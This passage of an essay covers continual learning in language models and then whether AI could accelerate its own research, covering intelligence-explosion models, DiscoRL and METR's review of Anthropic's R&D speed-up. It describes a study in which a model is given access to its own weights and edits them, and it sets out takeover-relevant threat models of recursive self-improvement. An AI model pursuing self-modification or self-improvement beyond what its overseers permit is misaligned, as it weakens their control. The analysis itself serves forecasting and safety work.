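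The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only the full record of its earlier tasks in its context window, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full record but only 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons and cost more than three times as much to run.

GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% both with plain context and with a memory system called Mem0, and the margins of error are wide. Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context beats special memory systems is therefore a little too strong. But paying more for memory didn't guarantee more learning.

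How much the systems learned also varied widely between fields. They learned most in sales forecasting and in monitoring radio signals. For Sonnet 4.6 with plain context, experience made almost no difference in poker, programming or the disease studies, although experts had confirmed that the disease studies contained something to learn. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite being told that their answers were wrong, much as Opus 4.7 did in ka59.

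These results fit the spring's ARC-AGI-3 scores and come from models of the same generation, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. They may be weak evidence about Astra. The gain measures a system against itself, not against people, so 25.4% is evidence of room for improvement but not of how a human analyst would have done.

The order of tasks matters too, because even a perfect learner gains little from remembering a first task that has nothing to do with the second. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) therefore built series of programming, research and language tasks designed so that parts of earlier solutions, evidence or procedures would be useful later. A bookkeeping equivalent would be to have an agent reconcile the bank statements before it prepares the annual accounts. They compared these series with ordinary ones that were not designed to make earlier work useful.

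In the ordinary series, different kinds of memory did about equally well, and the gains were often small. The controlled series showed more clearly which designs could absorb new lessons. Some memories made agents worse on tasks where the old experience didn't apply. Wang and colleagues' slot-machine networks had the same problem. Pooled learning could have it too, since a shared memory would hold many lessons that don't apply to a given job.

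Larger tests have followed. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five series of 100 tasks each and compares agents that work through them in order with agents that start each task from scratch. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests agents on office work with nearly 24,000 real files and 19 simulated applications, and agents must pass each level to unlock the next. Its results suggest that continual learning is still a key difficulty for current agents.

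The clearest sign of change comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which a model plays the opening part of a little-known wilderness board game ten times, keeping notes as it goes. The game has 21 objectives to find and complete, and only the better of the last two attempts counts. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts from this score what the same model scores when it gets only two attempts and has to do its best straight away.

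In July 2026, models completed about as many objectives with ten attempts as with two, or even fewer, and played far below expert level. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more. After Astra's release, the leading models' average scores passed the human median, and the models occasionally matched the best of the 13 people who completed Epoch AI's human study.

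Part of Astra's initial jump came from a single card that lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had found it too, but Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to test more than whether a player could discover one trick. A model can also score high without learning fast, since it can play well from its first attempt. Epoch AI tried giving models 18 attempts instead of 10, saw little benefit and stopped, whereas people can need dozens of attempts to master the game.

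## Whether notes and long context can replace lasting learning

In Epoch AI's board-game test, models improved over ten attempts by keeping notes, without any change to their weights. An AI bookkeeper could work the same way, writing down what it learned each day and reading it the next morning. Patel doesn't think such a system could ever do a whole job as well as a person. Nathan Lambert thinks longer inputs, better search and larger models will produce something people can't tell apart from human learning. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI can transform the economy either way.

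Anthropic's Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. It is unclear from either remark whether the solution would involve changing a model's weights.

### The saxophone lesson

Patel argues mainly by analogy. A student who has never touched a saxophone tries to play one, then writes down what went wrong. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes and tries, and so on through a very large number of students. Patel thinks no notes could let the next student play well on the first try, because at some point the experience has to go into a brain. A model with fixed weights is in the same position, since every session starts with the same weights plus whatever notes earlier sessions left.

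He's surely right about saxophones. Playing one takes fine control of lips, breath and fingers, which is very hard to put into words, and one player's instructions may not suit another's body. Javed told Sequoia Capital that if he moved his mouth and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", he would make a very different sound.

But a model's situation is better than the students' in two ways. Its sessions all start from identical weights, so advice that helped one session should suit the next, and those weights already contain a great deal of skill. A closer comparison is a professional saxophonist who can't form new memories. This player couldn't learn the violin from notes, but could learn from them that the drummer always rushes the second chorus.

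Notes can also include programs. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. A saved program is a skill stored outside the weights, like the route-finding tools that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself in a maze game. But programs only help with skills that someone can turn into a procedure. Patel says his video editors got good by noticing lots of small things about what his audience likes, and it's hard to imagine a program that could do the same.

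Patel's own experience with language models is less convincing evidence. When he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad. They improve after he rewrites a few paragraphs himself, but the model loses what it learned when the session ends. Mowshowitz calls this a "Skill Issue", because Patel could save the rewritten paragraphs and put them into the next session's input. That seems right, since he could start the session with many more examples of his style than the few paragraphs that improved the suggestions.

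Patel also complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undoes an improvement they worked hard on together because a summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests recording the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do, though he didn't know whether this worked yet.

A file of a hundred suspicious invoices might capture part of even our bookkeeper's feel for which invoices look wrong. The dispute is largely about how much of a job depends on that kind of knowledge and how much depends on knowledge that fits easily into a note. Epoch AI's test gives Patel some support, because models gained little from more than ten attempts. That may be the limit of what notes can do, or the models may just have been bad at taking them.

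### Lambert's reply

Lambert agrees that language models won't learn the way people do, but he argues on his blog, Interconnects, that they don't have to, just as aircraft engineers no longer try to build a bird. He considers Patel's problem "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He says models already pick up subtle things quickly from what they read, but nobody he knows has put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model can read. He cites an estimate that everything published on his blog comes to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit into an existing context window, though he says he had never tried it. In 2025 he expected models to seem to adapt rapidly by about 2027.

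An employee who read nonstop at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read 30 million words. That is about 40 million tokens, enough to fill 40 context windows of a million tokens each. A bookkeeper reads far less, so the text from a first year at work might fit into a handful of windows. This estimate leaves out everything else the employee sees and hears, but it suggests that Lambert's plan isn't absurd for office work.

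A reader of Patel's essay took the idea further in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. This reader, who had worked on the problem for almost three years, suggested treating an employee's entire working life as one very long session, in which the model keeps learning from its context. The comment also lists three obstacles:

- Windows are far too short. The reader puts a software engineer's career at about a million times the length of a million-token window, which must include much more than reading.
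- Long inputs are expensive. A standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so an input 40 times as long needs about 1,600 times as many comparisons.
- Extra material soon stops helping. The first few examples improve a model's work a lot, and later ones add little.

The third problem is the most serious for Lambert, because cheaper chips wouldn't fix it. The reader thinks better designs could overcome all three. Someone else replied that developers can't directly train a model to use something it read a trillion tokens ago, and doubted that input text can express everything a change to the weights can.

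*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that in-context learning probably recombines ideas a model already has, while changing the weights might let it form new ones. It's unclear how many jobs require new ideas in this sense. Astra invented a compact notation for an unfamiliar game without changing its weights, and a new bookkeeper mostly needs to apply known ideas to a different firm.

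### A matter of degree

Ryan Greenblatt's reply to Patel is about training rather than notes. Patel had imagined a model turning a user's feedback into practice exercises for itself, which he thought would be very hard. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work more simply, mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning does the same thing. Current models are worse at it because they judge their own work less reliably and get less out of each lesson, but he sees these as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He thought some simple extra training would probably fix Patel's podcasting problems, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use feature.

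A difference of degree in learning speed can still decide whether a system is employable. Suppose a person learns a firm's preferences from three corrections and a model needs a thousand. At ten corrections a month, the model would take more than eight years. Greenblatt's point gives a reason to expect progress, but the present gap still matters.

Other replies disagreed mainly about timing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave even odds that models would learn on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI to be doing much of the research by then. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called models' inability to learn this way the sort of limitation that holds "until one day someone discovers a magic trick".

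Mowshowitz's claim about the economy doesn't depend on any of this. He expects firms to build new ways of working around what models can do, rather than give up when a model doesn't fit neatly into a job designed for a person. He also points out that training people is expensive. Many employees aren't profitable for years, and an American doctor goes through college, four years of medical school and a residency. Few firms have put comparable effort into fitting an AI system to one job.

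This argument is most persuasive for work that is similar everywhere, such as preparing tax returns, because one large investment can serve thousands of customers. It's less persuasive for Patel's biologist, because no one will spend as much as a doctor's education costs to teach a model to read one lab's slides.

### Four places to keep a lesson

Suppose a client tells an AI bookkeeper that one supplier bills freight twice. The system could keep this lesson in four places.

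The first is the context window. As long as Monday's message is still in the window, the model can use it word for word. When the window is nearly full, compaction can shrink hours of work to a summary of a few thousand tokens, and if the summary omits the supplier, the model loses the lesson. Some newer agents manage their own windows. With Context-Folding, an agent opens a side branch for each subtask and keeps only a short summary of the result, so it needs about a tenth as much active context. GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with compaction and retained reasoning, which shows that good context management can matter a great deal.

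The second place is a file or database. At the end of a session the model writes a note, and in later sessions the software either loads the whole file or searches it for passages relevant to the task, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search can miss a relevant note, for example if an invoice uses the word "carriage" and the note is about freight. The model won't notice the failure, because nothing in its context shows that the note exists. But the client can read, correct and delete the notes, which is hard to do with weights.

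The third place is a small set of extra weights. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a model might contain a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million in all. LoRA leaves this grid alone and adds the product of two thin grids:

new weights = W + B × A

If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, training sets only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as in the full matrix. Transformer's article compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for changing recipes, but it would take an unwieldy number of them to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

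Titans, a design Google researchers published in December 2024, runs a small memory network beside the main model. The memory network's weights change during use whenever the input is surprising. After additional training, one version answered over 90% of questions correctly when the relevant facts were scattered through a million tokens of text. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

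The fourth place a lesson can be stored is the model's main weights. If the developer trains the model on Monday's correction, the lesson could be available in every later session without a search or any use of the context window. This is the closest of the four to how people learn, but it's also the only one that puts all of the model's existing skills at risk.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A very small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a model has only two weights and uses them to decide whether to flag an invoice:

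score = a × (1 if the invoice includes freight) + b × (1 if it comes from supplier X)

The model should score invoices that need checking as 1 and the rest as 0. Its first training example is a freight invoice from supplier X, which bills freight twice, so the right score is 1. Suppose training sets a = 1 and b = 0. The model then scores this invoice correctly, but it has in effect learned to flag every freight invoice.

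The second lesson is a freight invoice from an honest supplier, and the correct score is 0. Training lowers *a* to 0 but leaves *b* unchanged because supplier X isn't in this example. The model now gives every invoice a score of 0, including supplier X's, so it has completely forgotten the first lesson.

The model could have learned both lessons, since setting a = 0 and b = 1 gets both invoices right. Training on the two together would have found these values. Developers mix old examples with new ones for this reason, but a large model has learned too much for them to rehearse all of it after every correction.

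Brains seem to divide up the work of learning. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. A language model has no equivalent of the hippocampus unless its notes count as one.

Cursor gets around the problem by training on large batches of feedback from many users. Javed objects that this is a poor way to teach a model anything specific, because one user's lesson competes with those of 100,000 others.

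### Networks that can no longer learn

Continued training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a long series of image classification tasks. A network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. Each network was scored only on its current task, so forgetting earlier tasks did not lower its score. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as, or worse than, a far simpler linear network.

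This can happen even when the outside world doesn't change. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor that never changed. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every time. Most of the units in its network had become inactive.

A network's weights start out random, which gives it a variety of units to build on, and long training seems to use up this variety. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues therefore proposed continual backpropagation, which adds one step to ordinary training: continually replacing a tiny fraction of the least-used units with new random ones. A unit's usage is measured by the strength of its output and of its connections to the next layer. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), a robotics study, adapted this measure to favour units that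 still have room to change.

Continual backpropagation worked very well in the 2024 experiments. In one, a network learned to recognize 100 kinds of picture, five at a time. Ordinary training left it 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation removed that gap. A much older technique that keeps weights small also did well in several tests.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", but continual backpropagation mainly solves a different problem, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn new things. In the 100-picture experiment, Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old pictures so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. Sutton proposes curing forgetting by giving every weight its own learning speed and having the network learn those speeds. Most weights would barely change when a new example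 arrived, so the knowledge in them would survive. In the two-weight model, a would need to stay nearly fixed while b changed.

Nobody has shown that this works in a large language model. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than apply it to an existing one, because a network has to learn its learning speeds along with everything else. He and Sutton hope to build much better continual learners within a couple of years. The 2024 experiments used small networks because, according to Dohare and colleagues, a systematic study of language models would have been far too expensive.

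### Models that write their own lessons

Other researchers start with existing language models. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage of text, the model rewrites it in a form that should be easier to learn from, which MIT News compares to a student's study sheets. The model can also choose training settings such as the learning rate. The software then trains the model on that material, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for material that leads to better results. This is meta-learning, because over time the model gets better at preparing material to learn from.

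*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tested SEAL alongside its own method. The models had to answer questions about passages they could no longer see. Without training on the passages, the model got 31.9% right, and training on the plain text raised that only to 33.4%. SEAL reached 46.7% after learning one passage and 43.2% after learning 200. On ARC puzzles, SEAL scored 72.5%, while the same one-billion-weight model with only in-context learning solved none. But the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had left out those that seemed impossible for such a small model.

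SEAL takes a lot of compute because it has to train a copy of the model to test whether a lesson is useful. Repeating the process many times can also make the model forget what it learned earlier.

Google's Nested Learning project, from November 2025, addresses forgetting through the model's design. Its Hope model updates some blocks of weights often, to learn new material, and others rarely, to protect old knowledge. As an illustration with made-up numbers, one block might change every thousand tokens, the next every ten thousand, and the slowest every million.

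In one test, models learned to translate two languages they hadn't seen in pretraining, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on in-context learning lost most of what it had gained. A version of Hope with three levels of memory did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, and the researchers also modified an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

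Ali Behrouz, who led the work, said he doubted it was enough to solve continual learning. Bing Liu criticized the need for people to give the model neatly packaged data. A human-level learner would need to gather its own lessons from experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Google's tests also didn't cover learning new skills in real workplaces.

The 2026 sleep method builds on Hope and SEAL. It lets the model alternate between working and "sleeping", and sleep has two stages:

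1. In consolidation, the software activates unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned. It then clears the temporary weights in the faster block to make room for new lessons.
2. In dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned, deliberately mixing in some unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the most promising pieces, trains copies of the model on them, and rewards those that help.

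The sleep method raised the score on the passage questions to 48.9% for one passage and 46.2% for 200, a modest improvement on SEAL. Without dreaming, which supplies the practice material, the one-passage score fell to 35.7%, so most of the benefit came from that material. The sleep method also solved 80% of the ARC puzzles. Behrouz and colleagues used models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

These results are progress on storing facts in weights, but they don't yet show that weights work better than notes for this. A model that answers fewer than half the questions about 200 passages from memory would probably do much better if it could look the passages up.

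### A model that edits itself

In November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) published the most unusual attempt, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its marked answers to mathematics problems. The model could write code to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times to test the changes, but it couldn't use any normal training method.

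In eight sessions, the software checked each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edits in five sessions and submitted them in three. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models in the same family did badly under the same rules. The 2-billion-weight model changed nothing, and the 9-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

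The winning edit adjusted a single kind of setting throughout the network, and the model then finished more of its answers. Before the edit, it often ran out of space partway through an answer, and in one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The edit reduced this problem but didn't teach the model any mathematics, so it was not much like learning a job.

The improvements also didn't build on one another. Each session started from the original weights, so the eighth session's edit replaced the second session's instead of adding to it. Fan and colleagues describe accuracy that only rises, which is true of the version in use, but it rises because the best of several independent attempts is kept, not because experience accumulates.

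### Deployed models in December 2026

Apparently no leading lab has publicly released a general-purpose model that keeps learning by updating its weights as people use it. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a blog post from 27 October 2026, describes modern language models as "largely static" once deployed. Fan and colleagues, writing three weeks later, start from the same premise. A lab could have such a model in private. But with less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic unless very good notes count as a satisfying solution.

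Cursor came closest among companies with a product in wide use. It retrains Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, on users' responses to its suggestions. According to Cursor, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours. A version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor updates Composer, its larger model, in much the same way. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that recent versions of Composer are based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Cursor didn't need to pretrain its own model.

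These are lasting changes to the weights of models that people use every day, so it is hard to argue that models can't learn from use in practice. But everyone gets the same new version, so no copy learns a particular firm's habits. Cursor was still exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. To adapt a model to their own firm, customers in December 2026 still relied mostly on context, notes and retrieval.

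### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test this disagreement by putting a leading model to work for six months at twenty firms whose habits aren't described on the internet. One version would have fixed weights and the best available notes, search and context management. Another would have the same tools and could also update its weights. New human employees would do the same work and receive the same corrections. Each month, the models and employees would handle a new set of cases from their own firm, along with some older kinds of work to check for forgetting.

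Patel would be wrong about notes if the version with fixed weights kept improving for as long as the people did and ended up about as good. Lambert would be wrong if it stopped improving after a few weeks while the people and the other version kept getting better. If both versions stopped improving, the problem would be how little they learn from each correction, as Greenblatt suspects, rather than where they store what they learn.

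The experiment would also have to record costs. If a model with notes matched human learning only by rereading millions of tokens for every invoice, Lambert would be right about what the system can do, but the firm might still hire a person because it would cost less.

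## Whether fast learners would speed up AI research itself

A fast learner could learn to do machine-learning research. A model that became good at it could improve the algorithm it learns with, become a better researcher as a result, and then improve the algorithm again. This process could accelerate AI progress from within one company, whereas the acceleration Patel forecasts requires thousands of firms to hire the model.

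In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats the passage as the origin of a genre of forecasts. Good defined the machine by what it can do, so his argument applies equally to a machine that never learns, as long as it can design a better one.

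But "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. If each further doubling in speed takes four times as much work as the last, the successor needs two years to design the next machine, and that machine needs four years to design the one after it.

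### Doublings that get shorter or longer

A simple model shows when the loop speeds up and when it slows down. Software efficiency is how much useful work a given set of chips can do, so if it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, total research has to grow by a factor of about 1.4 for efficiency to double again. If r is 0.5, it has to grow by a factor of four.

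Now assume that AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and research speed rises in step with software efficiency. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the researchers are working twice as fast. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three go like this:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
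|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

If r were 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years. Real software has limits, so r has to fall below 1 eventually, and the model can't predict how much progress would happen before then.

The assumption that AI does all the research is also a big one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large the AI workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one test models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading companies employ thousands. But the estimate assumes that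 expert-level AI researchers will cost no more to run than current models.

### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis for Epoch AI. For three fields of AI research, their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, so on average the loop would speed up. The 90% intervals are very wide:

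- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Only the last one excludes a loop that fizzles out. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each field. They concluded that the debate needs experiments more than further modelling.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought used a similar range, from 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

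Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, use Ho and Whitfill's averages to project how quickly progress would speed up. The doubling time starts at 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Within about a year and a half, progress would be ten times faster, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

That timetable is a bit too fast for its r of about 1.4. It also relies on an estimate that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which would be surprising, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. If speed rises only in proportion to the workforce, as in the table above, the same r gives a tenfold speed-up in about 23 months, which would still be extremely fast.

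A larger problem is that the estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the progress credited to software may have required the extra computing power, in which case the true r is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

It's also unclear what "twice as efficient" should mean for a researcher. A company can use better software to run more copies of the same AI researcher or to train a more capable one, and a million mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two uses separately and finds that an explosion requires the returns to each to exceed 1. If that's right, an average above 1 isn't enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive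 and recommends preparing for the possibility anyway, which seems reasonable given how wide the intervals are.

### Chips for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI this takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If millions of AIs doing research had to share the chips that thousands of people use now, most of them might be waiting to run their experiments.

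Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, and an r above 1 is enough to sustain the acceleration. If it is below 1, even unlimited labour can speed up research only so far. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers. But in research on crops and computer chips, each advance has needed more effort than the last.

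Chan and colleagues interpret their data as ruling out explosive AI progress if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but leaving it possible if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data don't settle which is true. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, but some ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale.

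Even with an elasticity below 1, the maximum speed-up could be large. The formula for weak links in the economy also applies to research. If labour and computing power count equally, unlimited labour makes research 1.3 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.3, twice as fast at 0.5, and 32 times as fast at 0.83. A blog post with nearly the same title as Whitfill and Wu's paper, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates a factor of about 30 for a case like the last one. At that speed, research would make decades of progress in about a year, even if it stalled afterwards.

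Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reply that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. But better algorithms also make full-sized models more powerful, and if the models used in experiments have to improve at the same rate, researchers can't run any more experiments than before.

Some improvements also need more chips to be worth anything. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs and relatively little in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

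capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, from 100 to 1,000, adds nothing until someone buys more chips. If most improvements are like this, a company with a fixed number of chips would run out of useful discoveries no matter how many researchers it had.

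Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more optimistic explanation, that researchers may have found improvements that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year, and would have looked for other kinds if the supply had been fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that earlier studies underestimated how fast software was improving, which makes an explosion more likely, but also ignored the dependence on scale, which makes one less likely. So nobody can rule out this limit or say how soon it would take effect.

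### DiscoRL

Machines have already discovered at least one learning algorithm better than the ones people designed. Reinforcement learning needs a rule for how a system should adjust itself after a reward, and for decades researchers wrote these rules by hand. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a neural network learn the rule instead, and called the result DiscoRL.

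The method uses the two loops of meta-learning. In the inner loop, many agents play different games, and a second network serves as their learning rule. This network takes in each agent's recent outputs and rewards and sets targets for the agent to move towards. In the outer loop, the software adjusts the second network so that agents trained by it earn more reward. The agents also make some predictions whose meaning nobody specified. The second network learns which predictions are useful, and some of these predictions changed before large rewards or shifts in the agent's behaviour.

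The team discovered one version of the rule using 57 Atari games, where it beat every existing rule, including the one used by DeepMind's own MuZero system. It also beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the discovery. Another version, discovered with 103 games and other environments, did better than the first on several further tests. Finding the first rule took about as much play as three ordinary training runs on each game, which is very little compared with decades of work by people.

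This is direct evidence that a machine can improve how machines learn, and that the improvement can carry over to unfamiliar tasks. But DiscoRL doesn't complete Good's loop. People designed the outer loop, which ran on an ordinary training method, and the discovered rule improved game-playing agents rather than the system that discovered it. Schmidhuber's old proposal goes further, since its system would also improve its own strategies for improvement. The team also tested the rule on games, whereas the AI systems that do research today are language models.

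### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The closest study yet of AI speeding up its own development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study in which the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR, which took no payment, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October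 2025 this index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

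The doubling in speed matters for Good's argument only if AI caused it. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

One of those may have been the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before Anthropic had released any reasoning models. A slow start would make the later pace look faster by comparison, so test scores alone can't support the figure of 80%.

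METR had other reasons for that figure, but the public can't check them. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. That motive is plausible, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the point that matters most. METR did disclose that the redactions affected its key evidence. It also said that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence, even when they could see all of it.

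Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and makes it much harder to believe that progress was steady apart from a single jump when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The public data alone could fit that explanation. Most forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

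### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the real figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk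 Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then.

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November it said it had done so. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

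Other figures from the companies have risen too. AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

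These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries. In a July note, METR (2026) looked at Anthropic's report that each engineer was producing eight times as much code as in 2024. That increase could mean that AI has made coding at least 23 times as fast and engineers now spend most of their time on other work that holds them up. It could also mean that coding has sped up much less, but extra code is very useful.

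Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Anthropic used one in February to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion for other reasons, but objected that the survey's sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Later in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used METR's tests of public models to argue that the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly. They added that these abilities are getting harder to measure, which will make the next estimate less certain.

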